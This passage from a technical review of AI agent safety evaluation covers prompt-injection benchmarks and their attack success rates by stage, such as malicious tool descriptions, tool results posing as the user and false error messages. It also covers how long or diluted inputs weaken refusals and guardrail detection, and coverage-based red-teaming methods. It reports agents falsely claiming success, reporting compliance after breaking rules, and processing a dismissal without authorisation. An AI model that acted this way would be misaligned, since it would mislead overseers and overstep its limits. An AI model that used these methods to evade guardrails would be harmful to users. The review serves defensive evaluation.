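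Some attackers also want to keep the user from noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. To tell whether an agent had hidden something, a judge would often need to read both its tool calls and its final message, so judging a single call wouldn't be enough.

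### MCP Security Bench

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks at different stages of tool use. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to tools. An attacker can use it to publish a malicious tool, and the model will read that tool's name and description.

The benchmark runs 304 harmless tools and more than 400 malicious ones rather than simulating their results. It combines 65 user tasks with six attacker goals to make about 2,000 cases. Of its 12 attack types, five use a single method and seven combine two. The average attack success rate across nine models was 40.71%.

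| Stage | Attack | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Instructions in a tool's description | 17.0% |
| Invocation | A tool that asks for information it doesn't need | 74.0% |
| Response handling | A tool result that poses as the user | 50.7% |
| Response handling | A false error message | 43.4% |
| Response handling | Instructions in retrieved data | 18.9% |
| More than one | A tool that redirects the agent to another, which asks for information it doesn't need | 51.4% |

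The figure for retrieved data is less certain than the others. Every model's rate for that attack is a multiple of 5%, which suggests each model faced only about 20 cases.

The redirecting tool is a good example of Hofer and colleagues' point. It does no harm itself but directs the agent to another tool that does. Testing the agent's response to each tool separately might reveal both weaknesses, but not how often an agent would go from one tool to the other.

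Combined attacks also show that testers can't reliably predict the result of a whole task from tests of its stages. Against GPT-4o-mini, instructions in a tool's description worked 2.6% of the time and false errors worked 64.9% of the time. If the two were independent, an attack using both would succeed about 66% of the time, but it succeeded 95.4% of the time. For Qwen3 8B, the separate rates were similar, at 1.0% and 66.6%, but the combined attack succeeded only 22.1% of the time.

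Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models were more vulnerable, whereas Bazinska and colleagues found that they were generally safer. The papers tested mostly different models, but their designs may also explain part of the disagreement. In MCP Security Bench, an attack succeeds only if the agent can carry it out with tools. A weak model may fail at the attacker's task for the same reason it fails at the user's. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average attack success rate, at 19.7%, but this doesn't mean it recognised the attacks.

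To account for this, the benchmark also reports net resilient performance,

NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

where PUA is the share of user tasks completed under attack. A higher value is better. An agent that completes 80% of tasks and obeys half of the attacks gets 0.40, as does one that completes 50% and obeys 20%. Most companies would care which of the two they had, so the separate rates are more useful than the product.

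### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

An agent is easier to defend if it never needs to act on what it reads. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed five injection benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and concluded that none has tasks where the agent must do so. In those benchmarks, they say, the user's request already determines what the agent should do. A defence can then score well by making the agent ignore instructions in files and web pages, although real users often want it to follow a configuration file or a project's setup guide. By the paper's count, 34 of 41 published defences can't support such tasks.

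Their conclusion seems slightly too strong for AgentDojo, since *AutoDojo* identifies banking tasks in which the user doesn't specify the action. But they are probably right that such tasks have received too little attention.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, around five ways in which an agent may depend on what it reads. For example, it may take the account number for a payment from a document, or choose between two actions based on a weather report. The attacker changes the account number or falsifies the weather report. If the judge checks only whether the agent may use the payment tool, it will approve the call, because the user did ask for a payment. The judge also has to compare the account number with the right one.

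They tested several defences with GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Progent and Melon, which check the agent's actions, stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool, but did little against altered details, false conditions or corrupted calculations. Progent also made the agent much less useful, and the agent scored below 0.3 on ordinary tasks. *ARGUS* (2026) has since introduced AgentLure, another benchmark of this type, with 40 tasks in which the user deliberately leaves details for the agent to find.

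### Leaks without an attacker

Papers on agents often use "multi-turn" to mean several tool calls after one user message. Wang and colleagues apparently use it this way when they describe AgentDojo as multi-turn. A 2026 evaluation by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, however, combined tool use with a conversation in which a model played the user and answered the agent's questions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports the results.

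Nobody in these tests was trying to attack the agent. The paper contrasts this with AgentDojo, where a third party is the attacker, and with AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether someone can jailbreak an agent into completing harmful multi-step tasks such as fraud or harassment. The paper's 12 tasks included welcoming a new employee, handling a refund and writing a public help page. Each involved information the agent should not pass on.

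Each institute built its own version of the tools and ran all 12 tasks ten times with three unnamed models, for 720 runs in total. A judge model read each run's whole trajectory and answered 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions per task, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software). The institutes divided the tasks into two sets of six. The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%, depending on the model, the set and the institute.

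These figures partly reflect how strict the standard is. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria would meet all ten in only 35% of runs. The models met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria.

But some failures were consistent. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, two models handled the delivery question correctly every time, but neither had a fully safe run. The test had no version with a more patient customer, so it can't show how much the pressure contributed to the failures.

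A reviewer who read only the final message would also have missed some failures. In one refund case, the agent told the customer about internal risk flags on their account, then reported that it had not revealed them. In a flight-booking task, an agent added the flights to a calendar and said the payment had gone through, although the browser still showed the payment page.

The trajectory also shows whether the agent ever faced the risk. Baek and colleagues marked questions about an email's contents as not applicable if the agent never sent the email. For one model, 19.1% of the safety criteria in one set of tasks were not applicable. Counting those as passes would have made the model look safer than it was.

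Judging a trajectory was fairly reliable when the questions were this specific. On a 10% sample, people agreed with the judge model on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. But on the same six tasks, one model had 58.3% of runs fully correct and safe in Singapore's version and 35.0% in Korea's. This supports Lakera's complaint that full simulations are difficult to reproduce, although the two institutes deliberately built their versions separately.

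### Which failures each design can detect

Many of these failures happen in a single call. An email that contains an API key is a leak whatever came before it, and a judge who can see the email and knows the rules can recognise it. One-call tests work less well when the tester doesn't know which call to look at, or when nothing in the call itself is wrong.

| Failure | One decision, with its history | Whole run, judged by the final state | Whole run, judged by the trajectory |
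|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeys a planted instruction immediately | Detected | Detected if the action takes effect | Detected |
| The harmful call comes three steps later | Missed, unless the tester recreated that step | Detected if the run reaches it | Detected if the run reaches it |
| The agent does the same harm with another tool | Missed, if the scoring expects a particular tool | Detected | Detected |
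| The agent pays the attacker's account instead of the right one | Detected if the scoring checks the account | Detected if the check covers the account | Detected if the judge knows the right account |
| The agent reads private files it doesn't need | Detected only at the step tested | Usually missed, because nothing changes | Detected |
| The agent claims to have done something it didn't do | Usually missed | Detected if the tester compares the claim with the state | Detected |
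| The agent's search never finds the poisoned document | Missed, because the tester inserts it | Counted as a safe run | Visible as an attack that never arrived |

Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge the limitation in the last row. A snapshot can show what a model does with a poisoned document, but not how likely the system is to retrieve it. Similarly, one b3 application starts with an attack already in the assistant's memory, so it tests how the model reacts to the memory but not whether an attacker could have put it there. A whole run that ends after one task may also miss an attack that takes effect in a later session.

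Testers could use the two designs together. Snyk's software saves the history and the environment at every step, and can return to any step. When a whole run fails, a tester could take the saved input from just before the harmful call and rerun that decision hundreds of times. This would take much less computing than repeating the whole task, and the tester wouldn't have to guess which call to test. After a fix, though, the agent might cause the same harm through a different call, and testers would need another whole run to find that out.

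## Does a long context itself weaken safeguards?

An agent's input grows with every tool call. If the model later breaks a rule it followed at the start, the length of the input may be the cause, but so may other changes that came with it. The rule is now further from the request it should govern. The subject of the added text may make a forbidden action seem more natural. After many turns, the model also has more of its own replies to imitate.

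The right test for a long context depends on what weakens the safeguard. If the number of tokens weakens it by itself, a single prompt with enough filler will show this. If the number of turns is the cause, the tester needs a conversation. If the meaning of the added text is the cause, a test with neutral filler may miss the problem, however long the filler is.

### Padding with matched controls

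Padding is text that a tester adds to make an input longer. A matched control is a second version of the test that differs in one respect, such as the subject of the padding. Suppose the office assistant's input contains a rule against emailing anyone outside the company, and the user asks for such an email. Four comparisons would separate the possible causes:

| First version | Second version | What the difference measures |
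|---|---|---|
| No padding | 50,000 tokens of unrelated text before the rule | Number of tokens |
| Unrelated text before the rule | The same text between the rule and the request | Distance from rule to request |
| Unrelated text between the rule and the request | Text of the same length about impatient outside clients, in the same place | Meaning of the added text |
| Unrelated text in one message | The same text spread over 20 turns | Number of turns |

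These comparisons don't perfectly isolate the effect of a single change. For example, moving the padding also moves the rule to the beginning of the input, and adding 20 turns also adds 20 replies. The tester also needs to include a harmless task in every version, such as sending a permitted email, to tell whether a model that doesn't send a forbidden email at 200,000 tokens is following the rule or just can't operate its tools. Published studies generally make only one or two of these comparisons.

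### Long documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 cases, each pairing a harmful instruction with web text on a related subject. The texts average 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens. They are long only by the standards of earlier safety tests, since a context window of one million tokens could hold about 140 of them.

All 16 models did worse with the document than with the instruction alone. GPT-4o's share of safe results fell from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 74.2% to 13.4%. Part of the fall comes from the scoring. Lu and colleagues tested each long case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. The short version needed only one safe reply. If the document had no effect on GPT-4o and its two replies were independent, both would be safe in 0.737²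 = 54% of cases, so the scoring would explain 19 of the 33 points. It probably explains less, because replies to the same instruction are unlikely to be independent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation leaves more than 40 points unexplained.

In a follow-up on 400 cases, Lu and colleagues kept the length equal and changed the content. All four models tested were least safe with a related document, while random words and unrelated documents had similar effects to each other. Lu and colleagues also cut some of the longest documents down to their most relevant paragraphs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with only 500 words of relevant text, and adding more made little difference. The two Llama models kept getting less safe as the text grew. A fairly short test would therefore have caught most of the problem in the OpenAI models, but not in the Llama models.

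Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran jailbreak tests on older, mostly open models at up to 128,000 tokens. They found that context length mattered more than the content or number of examples (*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*). This agrees with the Llama results, and both papers tested that family.

Safety training on short examples may not carry over to long inputs. A different paper with the same name, *LongSafety* (2024), found that models trained on both short safety examples and general long texts were still not safe in long contexts.

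### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

A long context weakens safeguards much less when the harmful request is explicit. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and counted a reply as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful aim. For explicit requests, the average share of safe replies was 100% without padding and 95% at 64,000 tokens. When the models had to infer the aim from the text, the average was 55% without padding, 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000.

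Having to infer the aim therefore lowered the average by 45 points before any padding, and length lowered it by another 13, nearly all within the first 16,000 tokens. Models differed widely. On inferred aims, GPT-oss-120b fell from 91% to 40%, GPT-5.2 fell only from 85% to 78%, and Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 44% to 60%. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception on explicit requests, falling from 100% to 55%.

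As a control, Fu and colleagues also gave GPT-oss-20b harmless aims to infer. At 64,000 tokens it inferred at least 95% of them, so the long input evidently hadn't stopped it from understanding the text. Yet its share of safe replies on harmful aims was between 40% and 53%. More reasoning helped GPT-oss-120b, whose share of safe replies at 64,000 tokens rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 63% at high effort. Without padding, the share rose from 72% to 92%, so low effort looks much less dangerous in a short test than in a long one.

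### Guardrails and diluted evidence

Many systems also have a guardrail, a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 15 guardrail configurations on harmful passages surrounded by neutral text from Wikipedia. As the input grew, the harmful passage made up a smaller share of it:

share = words in the harmful passage / words in the whole input

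A fall in detection could come from the longer input or from the harmful passage making up a smaller share of it. To separate these causes, the researchers ran a control that filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage, which kept its share the same at every length.

| Input | Detected at about 250 words | Detected at about 32,000 words | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage in neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
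| The harmful passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

Length alone lowered detection rates by about 18 points, and dilution seems to account for most of the rest of the drop. The control may understate the effect of length because repetition gives a guardrail many more chances to detect the harm. The drop varied widely between guardrails. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, partly because it often stopped giving a readable verdict, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%. On average, the guardrails correctly classified safe text almost as often at 32,000 words as at 250, so a developer who monitored only false alarms would have seen little change.

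Some jailbreak evaluations use guardrails as judges. Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 66.1% to 14.5%, and the average across a smaller set of six guardrails fell from 68.7% to 27.3% when the neutral text came from real conversations. If such a judge reads a long trajectory, the measured attack success rate (ASR) may drop only because the judge misses more failures.

Chen and colleagues raised the average score of six guardrails from 64.9 to 82.0 by splitting the input into pieces of at most 512 words and flagging all of it if any piece looked harmful. The score penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Splitting will probably help less when no single piece looks harmful, as with the inferred aims that Fu and colleagues studied.

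### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added padding to harmful multi-step tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. They used the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, to make failures from poor planning less likely. The padding was random tokens, unrelated fiction, articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent should ignore. It came before or after the task description and ran to 200,000 tokens in most experiments.

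These are the results for random padding after the task:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Score fell from about 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Score fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Score fell by about 10 points |
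| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Tested with up to 10,000 tokens only |

The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects a contradiction in the paper. The abstract says the model's refusal rate fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the main text says it halved, which would be about 40%. The paper shows the rates in a chart but not in a table. Refusals fell substantially in both versions, but at the same length the model completed none of the harmless tasks.

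AgentHarm's harm score has the same ambiguity. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a harmful task the agent completed, so an agent can score low by refusing or by making mistakes. GPT-4.1-nano's harm score fell to about a third of its original level at 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks halved, and the share of harmful tasks that it didn't refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. Together these would reduce the harm score to

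0.5 × (0.60 / 0.95) = 0.32

of its original level, which is about what happened. The calculation is rough, because agents that refuse partway can still earn part of the score, but it suggests that lost ability explains at least as much of the fall as refusals do. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals.

The refusal rate also counts late refusals the same as immediate ones, even though an agent that refuses after several tool calls may already have searched for a victim's address or copied private files. Late refusals were a small share of the total, but they became relatively more common with longer padding, especially in Grok 4 Fast.

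The position of the padding had a clear effect even at equal length. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before, perhaps because the model then had to act on instructions far back in its input. This is evidence about the distance between the task and the agent's action, not between a safety rule and a request.

GPT-4.1-nano's harm score was highest when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks, but in LongSafety related text was the most dangerous. The two results may be compatible, since the harm score rises when an agent is less confused, whereas LongSafety measures only whether the reply is safe.

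### Standing rules over many turns

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether models keep following rules they read early in a session. In each of 4,416 trials, a model worked through a scripted debugging session that contained no attack. At turn 2 it read a file with eight formatting rules, three requiring something and five forbidding something. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked whether the summary followed the rules.

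In the study's best-known result, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. These figures come from one model, Mistral Large 3, and from one prohibition (never use bullet points) and one requirement (always include the incident number).

| Mistral Large 3's compliance | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
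|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No bullet points, with 20 extra tool descriptions | 50% | 53% | 37% | 43% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the extra tools, Mistral's compliance with the other three prohibitions never fell below 87%. Qwen 3.5 also used more bullet points as the session went on, but it often broke a requirement too, ending its replies with the required marker less than half the time at every depth. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. The difference between prohibitions and requirements may therefore be partly due to the particular rules tested. The rules against bullet points and code blocks forbid formatting that models often use in technical summaries.

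Another possible cause is that the model imitates its own earlier replies. Once it has used bullet points at turn 10, that reply is part of its input at turn 16. Similarly, a required incident number appears in each earlier reply, which may help the model keep including it. Gamage acknowledges both possibilities, and that nobody has tested whether a rule such as "never reveal API keys" would fade at the same rate.

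Some evidence suggests that real safety instructions can become less effective as the context grows. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that a safety instruction in the prompt gave less protection against jailbreaks as padding grew, until the model did worse with the instruction than without it. The tests were single-turn, so the number of turns can't explain the result.

### The padding controls and "safe turn depth"

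To measure the effect of added text, Gamage ran each session with and without descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, also had a matched control with 20 descriptions of neutral monitoring tools. The share of the effect that comes from meaning is then

(failures with cloud tools − failures with neutral tools) / (failures with cloud tools − failures with no added tools)

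The figure was 62% for Gemini and 100% for Llama, which suggests that the subject of the added text mattered more than its length. The neutral descriptions were somewhat longer than the cloud ones, so the comparison should, if anything, exaggerate the effect of length.

The effects being divided are small. The cloud tools raised the share of trials with at least one broken rule by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini and 7.3 for Llama. With about 180 trials per version, the margins of error are roughly 10 points for Gemini and 9 for Llama. Llama's increase could therefore be due to chance, in which case it makes little sense to divide it into parts.

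Gamage didn't run the neutral control on Mistral. From turn 10 on, the extra 10,000 tokens made no consistent difference to Mistral's use of bullet points, so its decline seems to depend on something else in the session, such as its own earlier replies. This result fits poorly with Gamage's overall statistical analysis, in which token count, but not turn count, predicted failure. In Qwen 3.5, the extra tools cut compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 60% to 10%.

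Gamage proposes a measure called safe turn depth, the turn at which compliance with a rule falls through 50%. If a is the last tested turn with compliance above 50%, b is the next tested turn, and C is compliance, then

safe turn depth = a + (b − a) × (C(a) − 0.5) / (C(a) − C(b))

With the extra tools, Mistral's bullet-point compliance was 53.3% at turn 10 and 36.7% at turn 13. Linear interpolation between these turns gives 50% compliance at 10 + 3 × 0.033/0.167 = 10.6 turns, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 16.7.

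The word "safe" is misleading here, because the model breaks the rule half the time at that point. If the threshold were 95%, Mistral would already have been below it at turn 5. Some of the reported values also don't follow the definition, which calls for results with the extra tools. Qwen's value of 7.1 turns matches its results without them. Nemotron 120B's reported value is more than 25 turns, but with the extra tools its compliance was below 50% at every depth tested.

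A limit counted in turns also depends on how much text each turn contains. Gamage recommends converting the limit into tokens, about 15,000 for Mistral, but this helps only if the rule weakens because of the number of tokens.

### Rules that drop out of the context

In a long session, a rule may disappear from the model's input. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026; a different Chen from LongGuard's) tested what happens to rules after compaction, when a summary replaces older messages. The rules included a ban on sending email outside the company and a spending limit of $100.

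Seven models never broke a rule while it was visible. After compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of runs, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. A judge model checked the summaries for five of the models. Violations stayed at 0% when the summary kept the rule and rose to 38% when it left the rule out. Violations rose most for rules specific to an organisation, by 50 points, compared with 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database.

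Chen included a control for length. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke the rules in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, but did so 60% of the time with a summary that left out the rule. Restoring the rule to the same summary brought violations back to zero. Length caused the failure only indirectly, by triggering the compaction that removed the rule. The control used only 5,900 tokens, so it can't show whether GLM-5.1 would still follow a visible rule at 500,000.

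In a smaller test, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software preserved. Reinserting the rules after each compaction, which added about 47 tokens, reduced violations to zero. A tester needs a record of what the model received after compaction to detect this kind of failure, since the full chat history would still show the rule.

### Long policies with tools

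*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on rules of more realistic length. Each of its 65 office tasks comes with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, or about 8,000 to 79,000 tokens. The agent has to find and read the handbook, then do its work with email, chat, calendars and other tools. Completed runs averaged about 30 tool calls. Programs checked whether the agent had done everything the handbook required and nothing it forbade.

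The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at maximum reasoning effort, passed 36.2% of runs. Many failed runs missed only one criterion, and allowing one miss per run raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9% to about 46%. But the missed criterion was often an important one, such as an approval or an instruction to stop.

Panavas and colleagues describe four common failures. Agents followed an immediate request that the handbook didn't allow, carried out a required check but ignored its result, skipped a check and assumed it had passed, or reported full compliance after breaking the rules. In one task, a vice-president ordered an employee's dismissal without the necessary authority. GPT-5.5 searched for written authorisation from the two people who could give it, found none and processed the dismissal anyway.

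Panavas and colleagues think the handbook's influence weakens with distance, across turns and tool calls. Their experiment can't confirm this because they didn't vary the handbook's length while keeping the task the same. In the dismissal case, the model had clearly found the rule, since it searched for the right authorisation. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) makes a similar distinction between remembering a rule and continuing to apply it. A useful control would give the agent only the clauses it needs. If the agent still processed the dismissal, the handbook's length would not be the cause.

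### How close the tests come to a full context window

Most of these tests use a small part of the space available in models with million-token windows.

| Study | Longest input or padding |
|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 5,424 words on average |
| Chen and colleagues | About 32,000 words |
| Gamage | About 35,000 tokens |
| Fu and colleagues | 64,000 tokens |
| Panavas and colleagues | A policy of up to 79,000 tokens, plus the agent's other material |
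| Kim and colleagues | 128,000 tokens |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | 200,000 tokens, and 800,000 for one model |

The 800,000-token test filled 80% of GPT-4.1-nano's context window. The model refused less often than at 200,000 tokens, but its ability had declined further, and it scored about the same on harmful and harmless tasks. This result reflects a small model's limits more than its safeguards. The newest models in these studies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, appear only in HANDBOOK.md. None of the studies in the table tested them near a million tokens, so their behaviour there is largely unknown.

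Cost is one reason for the gap. Hadeliya and colleagues mention it when explaining why they stopped testing GPT-5 on harmless tasks at 10,000 tokens. Detecting a 1% failure rate takes about 300 runs, which at 900,000 tokens each would use 270 million input tokens. If each run included ten tool calls, resending the history after each one would bring the total to about three billion.

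## Does higher coverage mean fewer undiscovered failures?

Tests that stop at 200,000 tokens leave most of a million-token window untried, and a coverage figure would make that gap visible. But raising coverage is worth the effort only if it leaves fewer failures undiscovered, and higher coverage doesn't guarantee that even for ordinary code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examines faulty programs written by language models, using test suites chosen to maximise statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score (the share of deliberately planted bugs that the tests catch). The suites triggered a moderate share of the faults but detected few of them, and the choice of measure made little difference. A test can run a faulty line and still pass if it doesn't check the part of the result that went wrong.

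Agents don't yet have an agreed measure of coverage. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), practitioners rely on judgement that varies between projects, for example by reading a sample of trajectories or choosing an acceptable failure rate. Three proposals from 2026 are more systematic, and their experiments give some evidence on whether coverage predicts anything.

### SafeAudit

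In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026; a different team from LongGuard's) ask what an agent could still do wrong after its developer had fixed every failure in a benchmark. Their method, SafeAudit, converts the benchmark into a short list of safety rules and looks for new cases that stay unsafe under those rules. Most cases involve ordinary users with vague or hurried requests, so the failures are closer to accidental leaks than to prompt injection.

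The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads each case in the benchmark and writes one rule for it, beginning with MUST or MUST NOT. The rule has to be specific, because general advice such as "verify all data" didn't prevent the failures.
2. The software tries every rule on every case and keeps the rule that makes the most cases safe. It sets those cases aside and repeats the search on the rest until no unsafe case remains.
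3. People remove rules that duplicate others. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this left between 7 and 20 rules per environment.
4. Another model writes new test cases for the same tools.
5. The software adds a rule to the agent's system prompt, runs the new cases and discards those that a judge model now considers safe. It then tries the next rule on the remaining cases, and so on through the list.

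The result is the uncovered rate:

uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after the last rule / all generated cases

Suppose an email benchmark yields two rules. The agent must ask which person the user means when a name matches several contacts, and it must not forward confidential attachments outside the company. If the first rule makes four of ten new cases safe and the second makes three more safe, three remain, so the uncovered rate is 30%. In those three cases, the agent might pay an out-of-date amount on an invoice, which neither rule covers.

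To write the new cases, the model first lists 25 sequences of tool calls, each with a point where it could go wrong, such as a search that returns two people with similar job titles. It then turns each sequence into 20 concrete cases, 500 in total. Chen and colleagues did this for 12 environments, four each from Agent-SafetyBench, AgentHarm and ToolSafety, a dataset of conversations that use real-world tools. They also generated 500 cases per environment with each of two other methods, an adapted version of SIRAJ and a single direct request to a model.

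Averaging the four environments from each benchmark gives these uncovered rates for SafeAudit's cases:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

The paper's main claim is that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe behaviour uncovered. The uncovered share averages 31% across all 36 combinations of agent and environment, but it is below 20% in 17 of them, including all 12 for AgentHarm.

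### What the uncovered rate depends on

The uncovered rate depends heavily on which generator produced the test cases. For Agent-SafetyBench's health environment, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the rate was 70% with SafeAudit's cases, 22% with SIRAJ's and 20% with the direct request's. The benchmark was the same each time, so these figures don't measure the share of all possible failures that it misses. SafeAudit's prompt also includes an instruction to discard ideas that a simple rule would block, which the direct request lacks, so its high rate is partly a result of its design. That rate is still good evidence that the benchmarks miss real kinds of failure, but it is weak evidence of how many they miss.

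The uncovered rate also depends on the agent. A new case counts as covered if the agent handles it safely, even if it would have done so without any rule, so a benchmark looks more complete when the agent is safer. In five Agent-SafetyBench environments, the uncovered rate was 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. The claim of "more than 20%" therefore doesn't hold for GPT-5, the strongest model in the study.

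An agent can also have the right rule and fail to apply it. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its ability to extend rules to unfamiliar cases, so other agents' higher rates partly reflect poor rule-following. Their analysis of the leftover cases suggests the same. A model classified each case by how the fault arose, at which step, and what distinguished the right action from the wrong one. On ToolSafety, only about 40% to 55% of the leftover cases were of a kind missing from the benchmark. The rest were familiar kinds of failure, so the rules should have helped. A useful control would be to reword the benchmark's cases and run them with the rules in place. If 20% of the reworded cases stayed unsafe, an uncovered rate of 20% on new cases would be very weak evidence about coverage.

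When the team replaced the judge with GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8% in the email environment and rose from 37.8% to 43.6% in the banking environment. SafeAudit stayed ahead of the direct request under both judges in all four environments tested, although its lead in email fell from 24.6 points to 12.2. The rules reduced success on ordinary tasks by only five points on average, so the agents hadn't become safe by refusing everything.

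Another check put the rules in three random orders. The standard deviation of the rate was between 5.2 and 8.8 points, which Chen and colleagues consider low. But in their published algorithm the agent receives one rule at a time, so the order should make no difference at all unless the agent or the judge gives different results on different runs. (The paper's prose could also mean that the rules accumulate, in which case order might have a real effect.)

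If results do vary, each case gets as many chances to pass as there are rules. Suppose an agent fails a certain case 90% of the time, whatever rule it has. With 12 rules, the case would stay unsafe throughout with a probability of only

0.9¹² = 28%

and in the other 72% of trials the procedure would credit the benchmark with covering it. This error makes the uncovered rate too low, while the generator's instructions push it up, and the paper has no experiment that shows which effect is larger.

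### X-AgentRed

Jung and colleagues start from the tools instead of an existing benchmark. For each tool, a model lists what the tool needs before it can run, what it changes, and what harm that change could do. The software draws an arrow from one tool to another if the first tool's effect can supply something the second needs. For example, creating a document supplies what a sharing tool needs. Reading a document doesn't lead to sharing in the same way, because it gives nobody permission to change who has access.

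The environment has 30 services and 914 tools, which allow 835,396 ordered pairs. The graph has 29,367 arrows, about 3.5% of that number, so a search that follows them can skip most combinations that make no sense. It can also reach unusual combinations of services that a model might not propose. The software selects paths that end at a tool that could cause harm, and a model writes a harmless user request and a starting situation for each path. The agent must always have a safe way to do what the user asked.

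The study tested four agents, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, with 250 scenarios each. It compared X-AgentRed with two earlier methods. STAC combines individually harmless tool calls into harmful chains. TRACE, which has nothing to do with the two papers of that name on conversations, divides harmful tasks into smaller ones. These are the averages over the four agents:

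| Method | Scenarios that led to harm | Tools used at least once | Tool calls per scenario | Model calls to generate a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-AgentRed | 19.2% | 41.5% | 23.2 | 22 |
| STAC | 10.5% | 13.9% | 7.8 | 55 |
| TRACE | 2.7% | 23.7% | 3.3 | 103 |

X-AgentRed came first on both harm and tool coverage, as one would expect if coverage helped testers find failures. But TRACE used more of the tools than STAC against all four agents and found fewer harmful paths. A tester who chose between the two on tool coverage would have picked TRACE and found 27 harmful scenarios in 1,000 instead of 105.

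The comparison between TRACE and STAC isn't entirely fair, though. TRACE's coverage includes tools it used during repeated trial runs, while each of its final paths has only two tools by design. STAC is designed for the agent to carry out only the last step of a chain, with the earlier steps already complete, but Jung and colleagues made the agent start from the beginning. They also didn't give the methods equal effort. A fairer experiment might rank the methods differently, but tool coverage seems a poor substitute for the number of failures when the two can diverge this much.

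Each result comes from a single run in a simulated environment. Claude Opus 4.8 generated X-AgentRed's scenarios and the tools' responses, and was also one of the agents tested. The harm figures also depend heavily on the judging. A scenario counted only if two judge models agreed. Requiring only one would have raised X-AgentRed's average from 19.2% to 43.1%.

The results also show a trade-off between finding more failures and finding different ones. When X-AgentRed changed some of the tools in a path that had already led to harm, the new scenario led to harm 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for paths chosen at random. These variations keep the steps responsible for the original harm, so many may expose the same weakness. ASPIRE's search had a similar trade-off.

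### Estimating how much remains

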